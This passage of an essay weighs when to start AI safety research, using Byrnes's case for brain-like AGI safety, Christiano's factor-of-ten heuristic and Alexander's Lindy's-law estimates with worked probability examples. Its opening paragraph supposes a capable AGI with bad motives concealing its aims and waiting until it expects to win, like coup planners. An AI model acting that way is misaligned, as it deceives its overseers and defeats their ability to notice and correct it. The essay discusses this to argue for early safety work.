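Problems may also stay small until it's too late. People who plan a military coup usually wait until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and working up to a serious one. Byrnes expects a capable AGI with bad motives to do the same. If it did cause small problems first, they would help only if people saw them as a warning. In early 2020, he recalls, pundits compared Covid deaths so far with flu deaths, even though Covid cases were growing exponentially.

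George's optimism is more justified for LLMs than for his own project. Governments, journalists and thousands of researchers have watched LLMs improve for years, but an algorithm based on the cortex could remain obscure until it was nearly finished. Still, Byrnes's estimate of a couple of years is a guess that depends on hardly any engineering remaining once the algorithm starts to impress people, and new methods often need more work than their inventors expect.

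Even a long warning might not leave enough time for safety research. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes grants that the research will be easier once AGI code exists, but says it would be better to know the solution ten years before AGI arrives, and better still 20 years before. He gives two reasons to start early that don't depend on the path: nobody knows how long the research will take, and people are slow to agree on anything.

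For example, suppose AGI is 20 years away, clear signs of it will appear in ten years, and the research will take five, 15 or 40 years, each equally likely. Researchers who start now have a two in three chance of finishing in time, compared with one in three if they wait for the signs. If it then takes another ten years to persuade developers to use the results, the chance of success falls to one in three for starting now and zero for waiting. Byrnes thinks ten years could be optimistic. People still disagree about vaccine safety, even though the evidence is excellent and interpreting it doesn't require predicting the future.

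### Byrnes's exception

Byrnes then accepts that one forecast would make his own research unnecessary. If prosaic AGI is about five years away, he writes, "we almost certainly don't need to think about brain-like AGI" or any other research programme. In the July 2024 version of the post, he calls that condition "an awfully big 'if'".

The exception makes the path probabilities matter again, because someone who is sure that AGI will be prosaic and will come soon should do nothing about brain-like AGI. Most people aren't that sure, so they need to know how much confidence is enough to justify doing nothing.

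Take the earlier programme that costs 1 and has a benefit of 20 if brain-like AGI comes first. Let *h* be the probability that prosaic AGI arrives within five years, and suppose that if it doesn't, brain-like AGI has a 20% chance of coming first. The expected benefit is

(1 − *h*) × 0.2 × 20 = 4(1 − *h*),

which is more than the cost as long as *h* is below 75%.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A straight line between the first two figures gives about a 39% chance of AGI by 2031, by any path. At *h* = 39%, the programme's expected benefit is about 2.4. So someone with fairly short timelines can still support work on brain-like AGI, although its expected benefit is about 40% lower for them than for someone who rules out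 prosaic AGI by 2031.

The exception may also be too broad. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that LLMs could become clunky but just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within a year or two. If that AI were brain-like, researchers would need a safe reward function for it very soon after the first AGI. LLMs could do much of the research by then, but in a hurry, and people would have to decide whether to trust the answer. Earlier human research would give them something to check it against.

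### Christiano's factor of ten

In 2016, Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later. He called this a simple heuristic based on diminishing returns. Presumably, many more people would have time to work on the problem if AI arrived later, so one early hour would add less.

If *s* is the probability of an early arrival, the share of an hour's expected value that comes from early arrival is

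10*s*/(10*s* + 1 − *s*).

For someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance, it accounts for 2/2.8, or 71%, of the value. That person expects AGI to come late but should still plan mostly for early arrival. With a 5% chance, early arrival accounts for 34% of the value, and with a 1% chance, 9%.

Christiano also thought that AGI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its chance of being prosaic is 90% if it comes within 15 years and 30% if it comes later. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the overall probability of prosaic AGI is

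0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

But if hours count ten times as much when AGI comes early, the share of their value that depends on prosaic AGI is (2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%)/2.8, or about 73%. So someone who thinks AGI probably won't be prosaic could still have good reason to work mainly on prosaic AGI. To decide what to work on now, planners need to know both how likely each path is and how likely it is to be quick.

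The factor is a guess, and it can't be the same for every kind of work. An experiment that takes six months might well be ten times as valuable if AGI comes early, but a theory that takes 20 years to develop is worth almost nothing in that case. The factor may also be smaller for LLM safety than it was in 2016. That field has grown so much that an extra hour of work adds less, even if AGI comes soon, while brain-like AGI safety still has only a handful of researchers.

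### Does needing a new idea mean a long wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if LLMs can't become AGI, though many people who doubt LLMs conclude that it is. He says the timing depends on how big a change AGI would need. LeCun would replace LLMs but might keep deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. So Alexander estimates how soon to expect a discovery as important as the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026, or modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

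He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. One way to derive it is to assume that today could equally well be any point in a paradigm's life. Suppose the paradigm is *a* years old and has used up a fraction *f* of its life. It will last *a*/*f* years in total, so it has less than *t* years left if *f* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *t*). If every value of *f* is equally likely, the probability of that is

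*t*/(*a* + *t*).

This probability is one half when *t* = *a*, which is Lindy's law. It is one quarter when *t* = *a*/3, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. Alexander therefore gives a 25% chance that a big enough discovery will come in the next three to five years. He notes that people who expect AGI from LLMs think it will take about as long.

The table applies the same formula to two other dates from his list of landmarks. The 75% column and the first and last rows are additions to his estimate.

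| Discovery as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

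The answer depends mostly on which row someone chooses, and the law doesn't help with that choice. Alexander stops at deep learning because the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. Someone who expects AGI to need a more fundamental change should use the last row and could reasonably wait a while.

It's also doubtful that today is a random moment in the transformer's lifespan. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the same formula would have given it a one in nine chance of lasting another eight years, which it did. The gaps between Alexander's landmarks are also uneven, with modern deep learning coming 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron and the transformer seven years after that. He thinks the next gap will be shorter than the law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AIs are starting to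 help them. But he also says that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs are still improving, which could delay one.

The next big discovery might not lead to AGI either. If there is an even chance that it will, the 25% falls to 12.5%.

Even with that correction, the doubters can't count on a long wait. For a discovery as big as deep learning, the formula gives a 48% chance within 15 years. Half of that is 24%, and if Christiano's factor of ten applies to the next 15 years, early arrival accounts for about 76% of the value of work done now. Doubts about LLMs are therefore a reason to wait only for someone very confident that AGI needs several big discoveries, or one much bigger than deep learning.

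### Early work for short and long waits

Suppose a quick project is worth 5 if AGI arrives within five years, and 1 if it arrives later, because the results will be out of date by then. A slow project is worth nothing if AGI arrives within five years, and 6 if it arrives later. With these invented numbers, the quick project is better if the chance of AGI within five years is above 50%, and the slow one is better if it is below. Safety tests on current LLMs are mostly quick projects, while research on human social instincts is mostly slow. People who expect AGI to come from LLMs usually expect it sooner, so people's views about the path can affect which kind of project they favour.

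Training new researchers takes the longest to produce benefits. About five people work on brain-like AGI safety. If each experienced researcher could train one newcomer every three years, the field would double every three years and reach 160 people in 15 years. If training started six years later, the field would have only 40 people by then. The money saved by waiting could pay for another 120, but there would be too few researchers to train them. This is a good argument against Hanson's advice to build a field only just before it is needed, at least if it is needed in 15 years. If it is needed in three years, starting now adds only five people.

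Mathematical and philosophical work is the hardest to judge. If Dai is right that some of the questions could take a century, people should have started long ago, but three years of work would give them only partial answers. Some partial answers are still useful. For example, a proof that a popular approach to alignment can't work would help developers even if nobody had found a better one.

Watching for new kinds of AI takes few resources and is useful however long the wait is, and even Hanson supports it. But those watching need to decide in advance what would count as a warning. In the discussion under Dai's post, one commenter said that people in the AI industry would notice problems in time and start working on them. Another replied that people at DeepMind and OpenAI had already noticed a problem and started work, and asked why that didn't count. For brain-like AGI, a sign that appears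 only when the new algorithm overtakes LLMs may come too late to act on. Earlier signs might include a system that learns from far less data than an LLM, or one that masters unfamiliar tasks without first imitating people.

Hanson worries that if the public is warned about AI risk long before it becomes urgent, people will learn to dismiss it as a false alarm. Byrnes worries that agreement takes so long to form that waiting until the risk is urgent would be fatal. Campaigners can reduce the risk Hanson describes by not tying their warnings to a date or to one kind of AI. A prediction that LLMs will cause a catastrophe by 2030 would lose much of its force in 2031 if nothing had happened, but a warning that nobody knows how to give a brain-like AGI good motives would still be worth listening to, unless someone had found out how.
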